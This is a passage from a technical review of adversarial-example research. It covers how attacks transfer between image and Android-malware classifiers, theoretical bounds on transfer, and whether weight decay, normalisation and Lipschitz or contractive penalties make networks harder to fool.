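To first order, the length of the source's gradient cancels out, so for a given target and budget the source's penalty can affect transfer only by changing the gradient's direction.

Demontis and colleagues use the negative of the correct class's score as the attacker's loss. This loss is linear for a linear classifier, so the formula is exact. The target then gives a wrong answer when εR exceeds the distance from x to the target's boundary, which is the fixed-budget condition derived for the 2013 experiment.

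The derivation also works for other norms. If the change to each pixel is limited, the best perturbation is the sign-based step that Goodfellow and colleagues used. If the sum of the absolute changes is limited, the best perturbation changes only the pixel with the largest gradient. In both cases one can still divide the transferred attack's effect by the direct attack's, but the ratio is no longer exactly a cosine.

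### Three measures

Demontis and colleagues predict transfer from three quantities. One is the size of the target's input gradient, ‖g_T‖, which limits how much any attack of a given length can raise the target's loss. Another is the alignment R, which depends on both models.

The remaining quantity is the variance of the source's loss across training sets:

V = E[ℓ²] − (E[ℓ])²

Here ℓ is the source's loss at the attacked image, and E is the average over source models trained on different samples of the same kind of data. Demontis and colleagues estimated this average from ten training sets. If the loss changes a lot from one training set to the next, its peaks move too, and a perturbation that reaches a peak of one model's loss may barely raise another's.

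The variance V does not appear in the transfer formula, and the argument about local peaks applies only to curved losses, so it does not cover linear classifiers, whose loss has no local peaks. High variance can still hurt transfer between linear classifiers, because weights that vary from sample to sample point in different directions, which lowers R.

The gradient size and the variance also depend on the scale of the weights. Dividing a linear classifier's weights and constant by ten divides its gradient by ten and its variance by a hundred without moving the boundary. Demontis and colleagues compare only models trained with the same algorithm, but the problem remains because a larger penalty shrinks the weights within a single algorithm too. Alignment doesn't depend on scale, so it is the most trustworthy of the three measures.

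### Eights against nines

Their main experiment used the 8s and 9s from MNIST. In each of ten repetitions, they trained the target models on 5,900 images and the source models on 5,900 different ones, then attacked 1,000 test images with L2 budgets from 0 to 5, without querying the target models.

They trained a weakly and a strongly penalised version of five kinds of model. The RBF SVM is a non-linear SVM that compares the input with stored training images, and the network has two hidden layers of 50 rectified units. In the table, the direct error is each model's error when the attacker uses that model's own gradient, with ε = 1. The transfer rate, with ε = 2, is the average over twelve targets, namely these ten models and two random forests, which classify by the votes of many decision trees.

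| Model | Setting (weak, strong penalty) | Direct error (weak, strong) | Mean transfer rate as source (weak, strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | C = 100, 0.01 | 96%, 19% | 22%, 69% |
| Logistic regression | C = 10, 1 | 89%, 60% | 31%, 51% |
| Ridge classifier | α = 1, 10 | 100%, 83% | 21%, 43% |
| RBF SVM | C = 100, 1 | 17%, 10% | 57%, 68% |
| Neural network | weight decay 0, 0.01 | 31%, 21% | 56%, 66% |

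In all five pairs, the strongly regularised model is harder to fool, and attacks crafted on it transfer better. The differences are largest for the linear SVM, where the regularisation parameter C changes by a factor of 10,000, and much smaller for the neural network.

All the targets misclassified 1% to 3% of the untouched digits, so the excess error is almost as large as the transfer rate. The strongly penalised linear SVM misclassified 2% and the weakly penalised one 3%, so unlike in the softmax models of 2013, the stronger penalty made the SVM harder to fool without making it less accurate. This fits Tanay and Griffin's claim that a weakly penalised SVM has adversarial examples that better regularisation would avoid.

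Stronger regularisation reduced input gradients along with the error. In their conference slides, Demontis and colleagues report an average gradient size of 0.16 for the weakly penalised RBF SVM and 0.08 for the strongly penalised one. When they increased a small network's weight decay from 0 to 1, both its gradients and its error under attack fell.

The transfer rates between linear SVMs separate the source's penalty from the target's. These are the rates at ε = 2:

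| Source | Target with C = 100 | Target with C = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| SVM with C = 100 | 27% | 11% |
| SVM with C = 0.01 | 80% | 70% |
| Direct attack | 100% | 79% |

A strong penalty on the source model helps attacks transfer more here than matching the target's penalty strength does. Attacks built on a strongly penalised SVM fool a weakly penalised one 80% of the time, while attacks built on another weakly penalised SVM, trained with the same C as the target but on different digits, fool it only 27% of the time.

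### Why a strong penalty helps the source

The alignments explain this result. Two SVMs with C = 100, trained on different halves of the data, have an average alignment of 0.14, so their weight vectors are nearly perpendicular. For two SVMs with C = 0.01, the average alignment is 0.88.

A simple model accounts for the mixed pairs too. Suppose each weight vector is the sum of a part that any sample of the digits would produce and a random part that depends on the particular training images. Suppose also that the random parts are perpendicular to the shared part and to one another. If a_S and a_T are the cosines between each model's weights and the shared direction, then

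R = a_S × a_T

For two models of the same kind with the same penalty, R is a². This gives a = √0.14 = 0.37 for C = 100 and a = √0.88 = 0.94 for C = 0.01. A strongly penalised source and a weakly penalised target should have an alignment of 0.94 × 0.37 = 0.35. Demontis and colleagues measured 0.32 for this pairing and 0.35 with the penalties swapped. The same calculation gives 0.36 for logistic regression, where they measured 0.35 and 0.37, and 0.29 for the ridge classifiers, where they measured 0.27 and 0.28.

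A strong penalty makes a linear classifier a better source by removing most of the random part of its weights. Since a_S multiplies a_T, this helps against every target that has the same shared direction, including weakly penalised ones. Attackers often get a similar benefit by averaging the gradients of several source models, which cancels some of the random parts. Demontis and colleagues point out that using a single strongly regularised model requires less computation.

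When the source models were trained on only a fifth of their training images, or 1,180 digits, the strongly penalised SVM's mean transfer rate at ε = 2 fell only from 69% to 64%, while the weakly penalised SVM's rose from 22% to 41%. Demontis and colleagues don't comment on this rise. A likely reason is that a small set of digits is easier to separate, so a classifier that tries to get every training image right doesn't have to tilt its boundary as far.

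Across all pairs of models, alignment had a correlation of 0.91 with the ratio of the transferred attack's error to the direct attack's error at ε = 1. Alignment had an even higher correlation, 0.99, with the similarity of the two models' perturbations, but this is less impressive because the best perturbation for a linear model points along the gradient, so the two quantities measure nearly the same thing.

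Penalty strength doesn't predict which kind of model produces attacks that transfer better. Attacks made on the weakly penalised RBF SVM had a mean transfer rate of 57% and those made on the unpenalised network 56%, compared with 43% for the strongly penalised ridge classifier.

Random forests also distort the averages. Even at ε = 1, every source produced an error of 42% to 54% on them. Demontis and colleagues found a tree in one of the forests that predicted 8 whenever a certain pixel exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack slightly changes nearly every pixel, so it is likely to cross such a threshold in each tree, whatever the source. Leaving out the forests widens the gap between the two linear SVMs, whose averages change from 22% and 69% to about 17% and 72%.

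### How certain the differences are

For each kind of model, Demontis and colleagues counted how many of the ten repetitions favoured the predicted order and applied a two-sided binomial test. If both orders were equally likely, the probability would be 2/1024, or about 0.002, that all ten repetitions agreed, and about 0.02 that at least nine did. On the digits, every p-value was below 0.01, so all ten repetitions must have agreed for each kind of model, on both which target was easier to fool and which source was better.

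This shows that the result doesn't depend on a lucky split of the data. It is weaker evidence that the result would hold on other data, because MNIST contains only about 14,000 images of 8s and 9s, and each repetition used most of them.

The minimum perturbations differed as expected. The smallest change that fooled the linear SVM had an L2 norm of 0.45 with C = 100 and 1.7 with C = 0.01 for one pictured digit, and 0.95 and 2.35 for another. The RBF SVMs differed less, at 0.85 and 1.1 for one digit and 2.65 and 2.9 for the other. Demontis and colleagues attribute the small perturbations to local peaks near the image in the weakly penalised models' losses. That can't explain the linear SVM results, because linear SVMs have no such peaks. The weakly penalised linear SVMs need smaller perturbations because their boundaries are closer to the images.

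Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, had found a similar pattern when they penalised the input gradient directly instead of the weights. The resulting networks resisted adversarial examples built on other models, while examples built on these networks fooled all the other models equally well.

### Android malware

Demontis and colleagues repeated the experiment on Drebin, a dataset of about 120,000 legitimate and 5,000 malicious Android apps. Drebin describes each app by yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission or contains a suspicious web address. The researchers kept the 5,000 most informative features out of about a million. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but not remove any, because removing them might stop the malware from working.

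They set each detector to raise false alarms on 0.5% of legitimate apps and measured how much of the malware it missed. With 30 added features, these were the mean transfer rates:

| Source | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 43% | 62% |
| Logistic regression | 53% | 64% |
| Ridge classifier | 25% | 44% |
| RBF SVM | 51% | 62% |
| Neural network | 58% | 62% |

Strongly penalised sources were again better on average. They were better in all ten repetitions for the linear SVM, the ridge classifier and the RBF SVM, and in nine out of ten for the other two (p = 0.02). The advantage was small for the neural network and disappeared with 10 added features, where both versions were at 35%. Strongly penalised targets were harder to fool in every repetition.

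Random forests did much better here than on the digits, missing at most 15% of the malware. An attack that changes only 30 features seldom affects enough of the trees to change the forest's decision.

The weakly penalised ridge classifier was a clear exception to the averages. For four of the five kinds of model, the weakly penalised version was the better source of attacks against it. For example, attacks from the SVM with C = 100 fooled it 34% of the time, compared with 16% for the SVM with C = 0.01. For the networks, the rates were 25% without weight decay and 13% with it.

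The simple model of a single shared direction doesn't fit these results. Two strongly penalised SVMs trained on different apps had an alignment of 0.64, and two weakly penalised ridge classifiers had an alignment of 0.53, so the weights each algorithm learned were partly reproducible. But the alignment between the strongly penalised SVM and the weakly penalised ridge classifier was only 0.03. Reducing the random part of a source's weights doesn't improve transfer if the remaining part points in a different direction from the target's.

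Demontis and colleagues also studied poisoning, where the attacker adds harmful examples to the training data. They found that poisoning attacks usually transferred best from a model regularised about as strongly as the target.

### Where the approximation fails

The transfer formula uses only the slope of the target's loss at the original image. Including the curvature gives

rise in loss ≈ r·g_T + ½ rᵀHr

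where H is the matrix of second derivatives. If the curvature is at most β in any direction, the first-order estimate can be wrong by up to ½βε². Doubling the budget doubles the estimated rise but quadruples the possible error.

Suppose ‖g_T‖ = 1 and R = 0.5. The formula predicts that a perturbation of length 1 raises the target's loss by 0.5. If the loss has a curvature of −1 along the perturbation, the second term is −0.5, and the attack leaves the loss unchanged.

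Demontis and colleagues note that the approximation can still hold for large perturbations if the model is linear or has little curvature, for instance because it is strongly regularised. The approximation is therefore more reliable for strongly regularised targets than for weakly regularised networks.

Curvature in the source causes a separate problem because it changes the gradient that the attack follows over many steps. The final perturbation may therefore not point along the gradient at the original image, in which case R measures the alignment of a direction that the attacker didn't use.

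The formula's accuracy also depends on the choice of loss. For a linear classifier with a score of 10 and a score gradient of length 20, the boundary is 0.5 away. The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−s)) is almost flat at this score, and its gradient has a length of about 0.0009. The formula therefore predicts that a direct attack of length 1 will raise the loss by about 0.0009, but the attack lowers the score to −10 and raises the loss to about 10. Using the score itself as the loss, as Demontis and colleagues do, avoids this error, but the curvature of a network's score remains.

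The formula also ignores the limits on pixel values, and it estimates a rise in loss, which may not be enough to change the label.

### Bounds from smoothness and alignment

In *TRS*, Yang and colleagues (2021) kept the curvature term and derived limits on the probability of transfer. They count a transfer as successful only if both models classify the original image correctly and both misclassify the perturbed one. They call a model β-smooth if moving the input by a distance d never changes the loss gradient by more than βd. A smaller β means a smoother model, and the loss is linear when β = 0.

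The bounds for attacks that may cause any wrong answer use these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P | probability that the attack transfers |
| ε | L2 budget |
| α | largest share of images on which the attack fails to fool the source |
| η_S, η_T | error rates of the source and the target on untouched images |
| R_min, R_max | lowest and highest gradient alignment over all inputs and labels |
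| c_S, c_T | thresholds for how far a perturbation must go along each model's gradient to change its answer |
| ξ_S, ξ_T | average losses of the source and the target on untouched images |
| B | upper limit on the length of both models' input gradients |
| ℓ_min | smallest loss that either model has for any wrong label on an untouched image |

The lower bound is

P ≥ 1 − α − η_S − η_T − [ε(1 + α) − c_S(1 − α) + ε(1 − α)√(2 − 2R_min)] / (ε − c_T)

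The thresholds come from the Taylor expansion. Let m be a model's loss for the most likely wrong label at the perturbed image, and let ℓ be its loss for the correct label at the original image. Then c_S is the smallest value over all images of

(m − ℓ − βε²/2) / ‖g_S‖

and c_T is the largest value over all images of

(m − ℓ + βε²/2) / ‖g_T‖

using the target's m and ℓ. Taking the extremes makes the bound hold for every image.

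The proof starts from the fact that a perturbation that fools the source must have a component of at least c_S along the source's gradient. Its component along the target's gradient can be smaller by at most ε times the distance between the two gradients after scaling both to length 1, which is √(2 − 2R). In all but at most a share α of cases, the component along the target's gradient is therefore at least c_S − ε√(2 − 2R_min). In the remaining cases, the perturbation could go as far as ε in the opposite direction.

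This gives a lower limit on the average component along the target's gradient. Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be much larger than its average, then gives an upper limit on the probability that the component falls short of c_T. If c_T is less than ε, subtracting that upper limit, the source's failure rate and both models' ordinary error rates from 1 gives the bound.

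Suppose the attack always fools the source and neither model makes errors on untouched images, and let ε = 1, c_S = 0.9 and c_T = 0.2. With R_min = 0.98, at least 62.5% of attacks transfer. With R_min = 0.88, the alignment between the two strongly penalised SVMs, the guaranteed share falls to about 26%, and it reaches zero at R_min = 0.755. Real attacks often transfer at much lower alignments, so the bound is very conservative.

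For real networks, the bound will often give no information. When a network is very confident about an image, its loss gradient there is close to zero, so dividing βε²/2 by the size of that gradient makes c_T very large. One such image is enough to push c_T above ε.

The upper bound is

P ≤ (ξ_S + ξ_T) / [ℓ_min − εB(1 + √((1 + R_max)/2)) − βε²]

and it holds only when the denominator is positive. If the angle between two gradients is θ, then √((1 + cos θ)/2) equals cos(θ/2). No perturbation can make a smaller angle than θ/2 with both gradients at once, so at least one of the two models feels less than the full effect.

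Alignment affects this bound fairly little. The factor in brackets is 2 when the gradients are identical and 1.71 when they are perpendicular. For example, if both average losses are 0.05, ℓ_min = 3, ε = 0.5, B = 2 and β = 1, the bound is 13% for identical gradients and 10% for perpendicular ones. Halving B lowers the bound for perpendicular gradients to 5%.

### What smoothness does and does not explain

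When β falls for both models, the lower bound rises and the upper bound falls, so transfer depends more on how closely their gradients align. Smooth models share most of their adversarial examples if their gradients are similar but few if they are perpendicular, so these bounds don't imply that smoother models always produce attacks that transfer better.

Without smoothness, perpendicular gradients offer little protection against transferred attacks. For example, two boundaries might both zigzag within 0.01 of the same straight line, with one slanting left wherever the other slants right. Their gradients can be perpendicular almost everywhere, but a step of length 1 across the line still crosses both.

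Yang and colleagues used this idea as a defence. They trained groups of networks that vote on the answer, with separate penalties on the alignment between members and on the largest input gradient near each training image. They then attacked each group directly, changing each pixel by at most 0.1 for MNIST and 0.01 for CIFAR-10.

| Training penalty | Accuracy under attack, MNIST | Accuracy under attack, CIFAR-10 |
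|---|---|---|
| Alignment only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Alignment and gradient size at the training images | 73.4% | 15.7% |
| Alignment and largest gradient size nearby | 93.0% | 50.5% |

Penalising alignment alone didn't help, which the theory suggests is possible. But the experiment doesn't isolate the effect on transfer, because smaller gradients also make each individual network harder to fool.

A weight penalty can reduce β without affecting transfer. For logistic regression, the curvature of the loss is at most ‖w‖²/4, so halving the weights and the intercept cuts this maximum to a quarter without moving the decision boundary. The upper bound also doesn't keep improving as the weights shrink. As they approach zero, both average losses and ℓ_min approach ln 2, and the bound approaches 2, which does not constrain a probability.

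The bounds also use one β for both models, so they can't separate the benefit of a smooth source from that of a smooth target. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) restates the lower bound with a separate curvature for each model, measured only on the data. In this version, a smoother source raises c_S and therefore the guaranteed rate of transfer, if the alignment stays the same. But a change in training that smooths the source may also turn its gradients away from the target's. The paper's test results on deep networks partly conflict with the 2019 advice to regularise the source strongly.

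## Whether a larger weight penalty makes deep networks harder to fool

The linear classifiers in the preceding experiments and a few small networks became harder to fool as their weight penalty grew. For deep networks, the evidence doesn't support a general rule. A larger penalty helps in some settings, does almost nothing in others, and does harm when it is strong enough to make the network underfit. This is partly because the penalty acts on the size of the weights, which in a deep network is a poor guide to where the decision boundary is.

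### Shrinking the weights without moving the boundary

Multiplying the input of a rectified unit by a positive number a multiplies its output by a. In a network with K layers and no bias terms, multiplying every weight by a therefore multiplies every score by a^K. The highest score at each input remains the highest, so no decision boundary moves. The same holds with biases if those in layer k are multiplied by a^k. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) notes that the robustness of such a network depends only on the direction of its weight vector, not its length.

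Scaling down all the weights shrinks the input gradient by the same factor as the scores. Suppose the top score of a three-layer network leads the runner-up by 8, and the gradient of that lead has length 4. Halving all the weights reduces the lead to 1 and the gradient's length to 0.5. To first order, the distance to the decision boundary is the lead divided by the gradient's length, which is 2 in both cases, so the network is as easy to fool as before.

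The same is true of curvature. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, use an earlier result that limits the minimum perturbation norm from below by

c/‖g‖ − 2σc²/‖g‖³

where c is the rise in loss needed for an error, g is the input gradient and σ is the largest curvature. The formula also works if c, g and σ describe the lead of one score over another. With c = 1, ‖g‖ = 2 and σ = 0.4, the perturbation must have a length of at least 0.4. Halving all the scores gives c = 0.5, ‖g‖ = 1 and σ = 0.2, and the limit is still 0.4.

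Finding that weight decay made a network's gradients smaller or its loss smoother does not by itself show that the network is harder to fool. The penalty can still move the decision boundary indirectly, because images the network already classifies correctly keep more influence on training when the scores are small. Experiments are needed to determine whether this moves the boundary away from the data.

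### Batch normalisation

Most image classifiers since 2015 use batch normalisation, which weakens the link further. Batch normalisation subtracts the mean over the current batch of images from the input to each unit, then divides by the standard deviation. If the weights into a unit double, the standard deviation also doubles, so the normalised input stays the same.

van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, worked out what this does to the penalty. Any function that the network can compute with large weights, it can also compute with weights a thousand times smaller. The penalty therefore makes the weights small without favouring a simpler function, and λ has no effect on which function is best. The exception is the top of the network, where no normalisation follows.

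Weight decay still affects training, because a step of a given size turns a smaller weight vector further. For plain gradient descent, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖², where η is the nominal learning rate. Noisy gradients make the weights grow and the penalty makes them shrink, and the two effects balance when ‖w‖ is proportional to the fourth root of η/λ. The effective learning rate is then proportional to √(ηλ). (The paper prints √(η/λ), but its own value for ‖w‖ gives √(ηλ), which its experiments also support.) Multiplying λ by 100 therefore raises the effective learning rate tenfold.

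Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) confirmed this experimentally in *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*. On CIFAR-100, weight decay raised the test accuracy of a 32-layer residual network from 73.6% to 77.7%. They then trained the network without weight decay, but after each pass through the data they rescaled every layer's weights to the length they had reached in the run with weight decay. The rescaling doesn't immediately change any predictions, yet it closed nearly the whole accuracy gap. Adding weight decay to the top layer alone closed the rest.

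That experiment measured accuracy on clean images. If weight decay also changes the robustness of such a network, it probably does so in the same way, through the learning rate rather than by limiting the final function.

Batch normalisation may reduce robustness more than the weight penalty increases it. Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, found that batch normalisation lowered robustness to small perturbations by double-digit percentages on five standard datasets. When they replaced it with weight decay, vulnerability no longer depended on the number of input dimensions. This favours weight decay, but they removed batch normalisation and added the penalty together, so the result doesn't show what a larger λ would do in a network that keeps its normalisation.

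*New Interpretations of Normalization Methods in Deep Learning* (2020) comes closer to that case. Its CIFAR-10 networks stayed vulnerable under every scale-invariant normalisation method, and weight decay helped only a little. The paper's explanation is that growing weights amplify the attack, but this can't be right for a layer whose output does not depend on the size of its weights. A change in the effective learning rate is a more plausible reason for the small gain.

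### A penalty protects only the space it acts on

Rescaling the inputs first can remove the benefit of a penalty, even for a linear classifier. Tanay and Griffin showed this with their SVMs for telling 3s from 7s. They tried two standard kinds of preprocessing. Pixelwise normalisation divides each pixel by its standard deviation. PCA whitening rotates the data onto its principal components, which are uncorrelated, and then divides each component by its standard deviation.

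They chose C to minimise the error in each case and got test errors of 1.2% and 1.5%, slightly lower than without preprocessing. But the tilting angles, measured in the original pixel space, were 0.95 and 1.00 of a right angle. Both are larger than the angle of any SVM in their penalty sweep, including the least penalised one.

Suppose the data have standard deviation s along some direction. The SVM is trained on x/s instead of x, so a weight of v on the rescaled input is equivalent to a weight of v/s on the original. The penalty depends on v², while the distance to the boundary in pixel space depends on v/s. If s is tiny, the classifier can have a very large pixel weight and still incur only a small penalty.

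For example, suppose two directions have standard deviations of 1 and 0.001, and the SVM learns the weights (1, 0.1) on the rescaled inputs. For an input with a score of 1, the boundary is about 1 away in the rescaled space. In the original space the weights are (1, 100), and the boundary is only 0.01 away.

After PCA whitening, the distance between an image and its adversarial example fell to about 10⁻¹⁸. This was partly because rounding errors left traces of variance in directions that should have had none, and whitening magnified them until they dominated the weights. Tanay and Griffin note that setting a minimum variance for rescaling would prevent this. An ordinary image file, with 256 levels per pixel, couldn't store so small a change. The result for pixelwise normalisation is less extreme but more worrying, because that procedure is common and the classifier's test error looked excellent.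 An attacker could change the classifier's answer by altering pixels at the edge of the image that have nothing to do with the digit.

Tanay and Griffin concluded that an L2 penalty helps only when it applies directly to pixels. In a deep network, only the first layer's weights multiply pixels. Every later layer works on features that earlier layers have already stretched and squeezed, and batch normalisation gives those features similar variances, much as pixelwise normalisation does. This is only an analogy, but it gives a reason to doubt that penalising all layers equally would protect distances in pixel space.

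### Small weights that bring the boundary closer

If a linear classifier gives every training image a score of at least 1 for its own class, the image nearest the boundary is at least 1/‖w‖ away from it, so the smallest weights give the widest margin. Vardi and colleagues proved that the smallest weights no longer guarantee the widest margin once the network has a hidden layer.

They studied two-layer networks of rectified units without any explicit penalty. Their training method was gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once such a network classifies all its training data correctly, the loss keeps falling as the weights grow. Earlier work had shown that the direction of the weights then approaches a stationary point of this problem:

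minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ N(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training input

Here θ contains all the weights and biases, and N(x) is the network's output. Training thus favours small weights for a given margin, as a very weak penalty would.

A small example from their paper shows what can go wrong. It has d training inputs with d coordinates each. Input i is √d in coordinate i and zero elsewhere. Half of the inputs are labelled +1 and half −1. The two networks below have one hidden unit per training input, and each gives every training input a score of exactly 1 for the correct class. The numbers are for d = 784.

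| | Weights into unit j | Bias | Sum of squared parameters | Length needed to change a training input's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | 2xⱼ/d | −1 | 1,572 | at least 14 |
| Second network | xⱼ/d | 0 | 785 | just over 1.4 is enough |

In the first network, each unit responds to one training input, and the negative bias keeps the other units off until the input has moved by √d/2, or 14. The second network has no bias, so the other units are exactly at the threshold for switching on, and one short perturbation can switch on all 392 units of the opposite class. Each adds very little to the score, but together they outweigh the unit that matches the input. A weight penalty favours the second network because the sum of its squared parameters is half as large.

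The general theorem covers training inputs of length √d that are nearly perpendicular to one another. If p is the largest inner product between any two of them, in absolute value, the number of inputs m must satisfy

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1))

and each class must make up at least a fixed share of the data. Every network at a stationary point of the minimisation problem then has one perturbation direction that, up to its sign, changes the label of every training input. The length needed is at most proportional to √(d/m). A sufficiently wide network that needs perturbations proportional to √d also exists, but training doesn't find it.

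If m grows in proportion to d and the inner products stay bounded, the perturbation doesn't grow with d. For random inputs, the theorem allows roughly √d training examples, and the perturbation grows roughly like the fourth root of d. With d = 10,000, the fourth root is 10 and the square root is 100, though the theorem doesn't specify the constants.

These conditions exclude most real data, which come in clusters of similar images. An extension of the theorem requires them only for inputs exactly on the margin. Experiments on random data went further, with up to d^1.5 training examples. The perturbations remained far shorter than √d, and changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made hardly any difference.

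The theorem doesn't involve the penalty strength λ, so it can't show that a larger penalty makes a network easier to fool. But it refutes the general argument that a preference for small weights must push the boundary away from images, even the training images.

### Directions that the data never use

For data that fill only a flat subspace, Melamed and colleagues reached a more favourable result. With an L2 penalty, every training step multiplies the first-layer weights in the unused directions by 1 − ηλ. After T steps, the part of the input gradient that is perpendicular to the data has a length of at most

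(1 − ηλ)^T × √(2kℓ/(md))

where ℓ of the d input directions are unused and k of the m hidden units are active. Without the penalty, this part of the gradient is at least half as large as the square root.

The effect depends on the learning rate and training time as well as λ. With η = 0.1 and 10,000 steps, the first factor is 0.90 for λ = 0.0001, 0.37 for λ = 0.001 and 0.00005 for λ = 0.01. This is one case where a larger penalty steadily helps.

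When a constant share of the directions is unused, an ordinary network in this setting has adversarial perturbations whose length is roughly the size of its output. Near the margin, that output grows only like a power of log d, while the inputs have length √d. If the decay factor falls to 1/√(2d), the gradient bound becomes 1/√d, which suggests that a perturbation perpendicular to the data must be about as long as the input. For 784 pixels, this requires a λ of about 0.0037 with the same η and number of steps. However, the theorem bounds only the gradient at the input, not the minimum perturbation norm, and it assumes that training changes only the first layer.

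The two theorems seem to disagree about small weights, but they concern different perturbations:

| | Vardi and colleagues | Melamed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | nearly perpendicular inputs, few compared with d | inputs in a flat subspace |
| Explicit penalty | none | L2 with strength λ |
| Direction of the perturbation | a combination of training inputs | perpendicular to all the data |
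| Length | at most about √(d/m), though √d is possible | about the size of the output without a penalty; gradient consistent with √d under a strong one |

Both can be true of the same network, because weight decay can remove its sensitivity to changes that never occur in the data without reducing its vulnerability to changes that do.

Melamed and colleagues projected MNIST onto 32 dimensions, trained three-layer networks with progressively smaller initial first-layer weights, and attacked 200 inputs. Smaller initial weights have the same effect as weight decay in directions perpendicular to the data. As the initial weights shrank, the distance to the decision boundary grew for perpendicular and unrestricted attacks, but it hardly changed for attacks confined to the 32 dimensions.

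### Penalising how strongly the network responds

If the size of the weights is the wrong quantity to penalise, one can instead penalise how much the output changes when the input changes. Szegedy and colleagues suggested this in 2013, based on their upper bounds for how much each layer can stretch a perturbation. For a layer of rectified units, the bound is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. Multiplying the bounds of all the layers gives a Lipschitz bound L for the whole network.

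A perturbation r can change the list of scores by at most L‖r‖, and the gap between two scores by at most √2 times that. If the top score leads by M, no perturbation shorter than

M / (√2 L)

can change the answer. For three layers with bounds of 2, 3 and 1.5, L is 9, and a lead of 9 guarantees a minimum norm of at least 0.71. This is a true lower limit, but usually a very low one, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most.

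Weight decay affects L only roughly, because the sum of a matrix's squared weights equals the sum of all its squared singular values, whereas L depends only on the largest. For example, a matrix that leaves 100 dimensions unchanged and one that stretches a single direction tenfold can both have a squared sum of 100, so weight decay penalises them equally. A Lipschitz penalty is larger for the second matrix, but it has the rescaling problem too, since halving all the weights reduces L and the lead M by the same factor. It can help only to the extent that the training loss keeps the lead large.

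Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried a related penalty soon after the first adversarial examples appeared. They trained "contractive" networks with a penalty on the size of each layer's derivative with respect to its input, measured at the training images. Penalising the derivative of the whole network would have been more direct but would have taken too much computation. They then looked for minimum perturbations on MNIST with a version of the 2013 search that needed less computation, using one value of c per network instead of one per image.

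| Network | Test error, ordinary | Test error, contractive | RMS distortion, ordinary | RMS distortion, contractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100-10 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.107 |
| 200-200-10 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.087 | 0.102 |
| Autoencoder | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.098 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.095 | 0.106 |

(Their formula for distortion omits the square root, but the values make sense only as RMS distortions.)

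All four networks became harder to fool, by between 8% and 27%, and three of them lost some accuracy. In L2 terms, the largest gain was from 2.4 to 3.0. Much of this gain in robustness doesn't require a penalty on derivatives. When Gu and Rigazio instead added random noise to every layer of the 200-200-10 network during training, the distortion needed to fool it rose to 0.099, with the same test error as the contractive version.

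The difference in distortion between Gu and Rigazio's ordinary networks and those of 2013 may not be due to weight decay. Gu and Rigazio used a nominal weight decay of 0.001, a hundred times the 0.00001 used in the hidden layers in 2013, and their 100-100-10 network has a distortion of 0.084, compared with 0.058 in 2013. But they also replaced the sigmoid units with rectified ones and changed the attack. When Bell repeated the 2013 experiment, the 200-200-10 network had a distortion of 0.089, about the same as Gu and Rigazio's 0.087, so differences in the search alone could explain the gap.

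### Weight decay during adversarial training

Weight decay has a clearer role in networks that also train on adversarial examples. These networks show robust overfitting, which means that late in training, their accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising while their accuracy on attacked new images falls.

In *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* (2023), Ghiasi, Shafahi and Ardekani trained a large residual network on CIFAR-10 with many values of λ. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. With a small λ, the network overfitted. With a large λ, it didn't overfit, but it could no longer fit the attacked training images, and its robustness fell. The best value was in between, at 0.00089.

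They then let λ vary during training. At each step they set it to

λ = κ ‖∇w‖ / ‖w‖

where ∇w is the gradient of the classification loss with respect to the weights and κ is a constant. This keeps the pull of the penalty in a fixed proportion to the pull of the loss. They compared it with the best fixed λ on six datasets, using a strong combination of attacks called AutoAttack at the same budget.

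| Dataset | Best fixed λ | Accuracy under attack, fixed | Accuracy under attack, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00089 | 45.2% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.0005 | 22.5% | 27.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.00211 | 16.7% | 19.7% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.0000005 | 44.2% | 47.1% |
| FashionMNIST | 0.00089 | 78.7% | 79.2% |
| Flowers | 0.005 | 32.4% | 39.2% |

The best fixed λ differs by a factor of 10,000 between the house-number and flower datasets, so a rule that more weight decay gives more robustness would be useless here.

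The adaptive method also improved clean accuracy on five of the six datasets, even though more robust networks are usually less accurate. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the length of the weight vector from 35.6 to 7.1. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the smaller weights may have contributed to the better results. In a network with batch normalisation, smaller weights can't improve results directly, but by van Laarhoven's formula, weights a fifth as long give an effective learning rate 25 times higher, which could well matter.

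These accuracies are measured at a fixed perturbation budget ε. If an attack always finds a fooling perturbation within the budget when one exists, accuracy equals the share of images that the network classifies correctly and whose minimum adversarial perturbation has a norm above ε. A rise from 45% to 50% therefore means that more images are classified correctly and lie farther than ε from the decision boundary. It does not show how much the average distance to the boundary changed. It also does not isolate the effect of weight decay, because all of these networks were trained on adversarial examples.

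### Weight decay on its own

There is less evidence for weight decay without adversarial training, and it is more mixed. Some of the most favourable results come from small networks. According to *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, shallow convolutional networks with a strong L2 penalty came closer to the leading adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 than several more elaborate defences did, with only 1% as many parameters.

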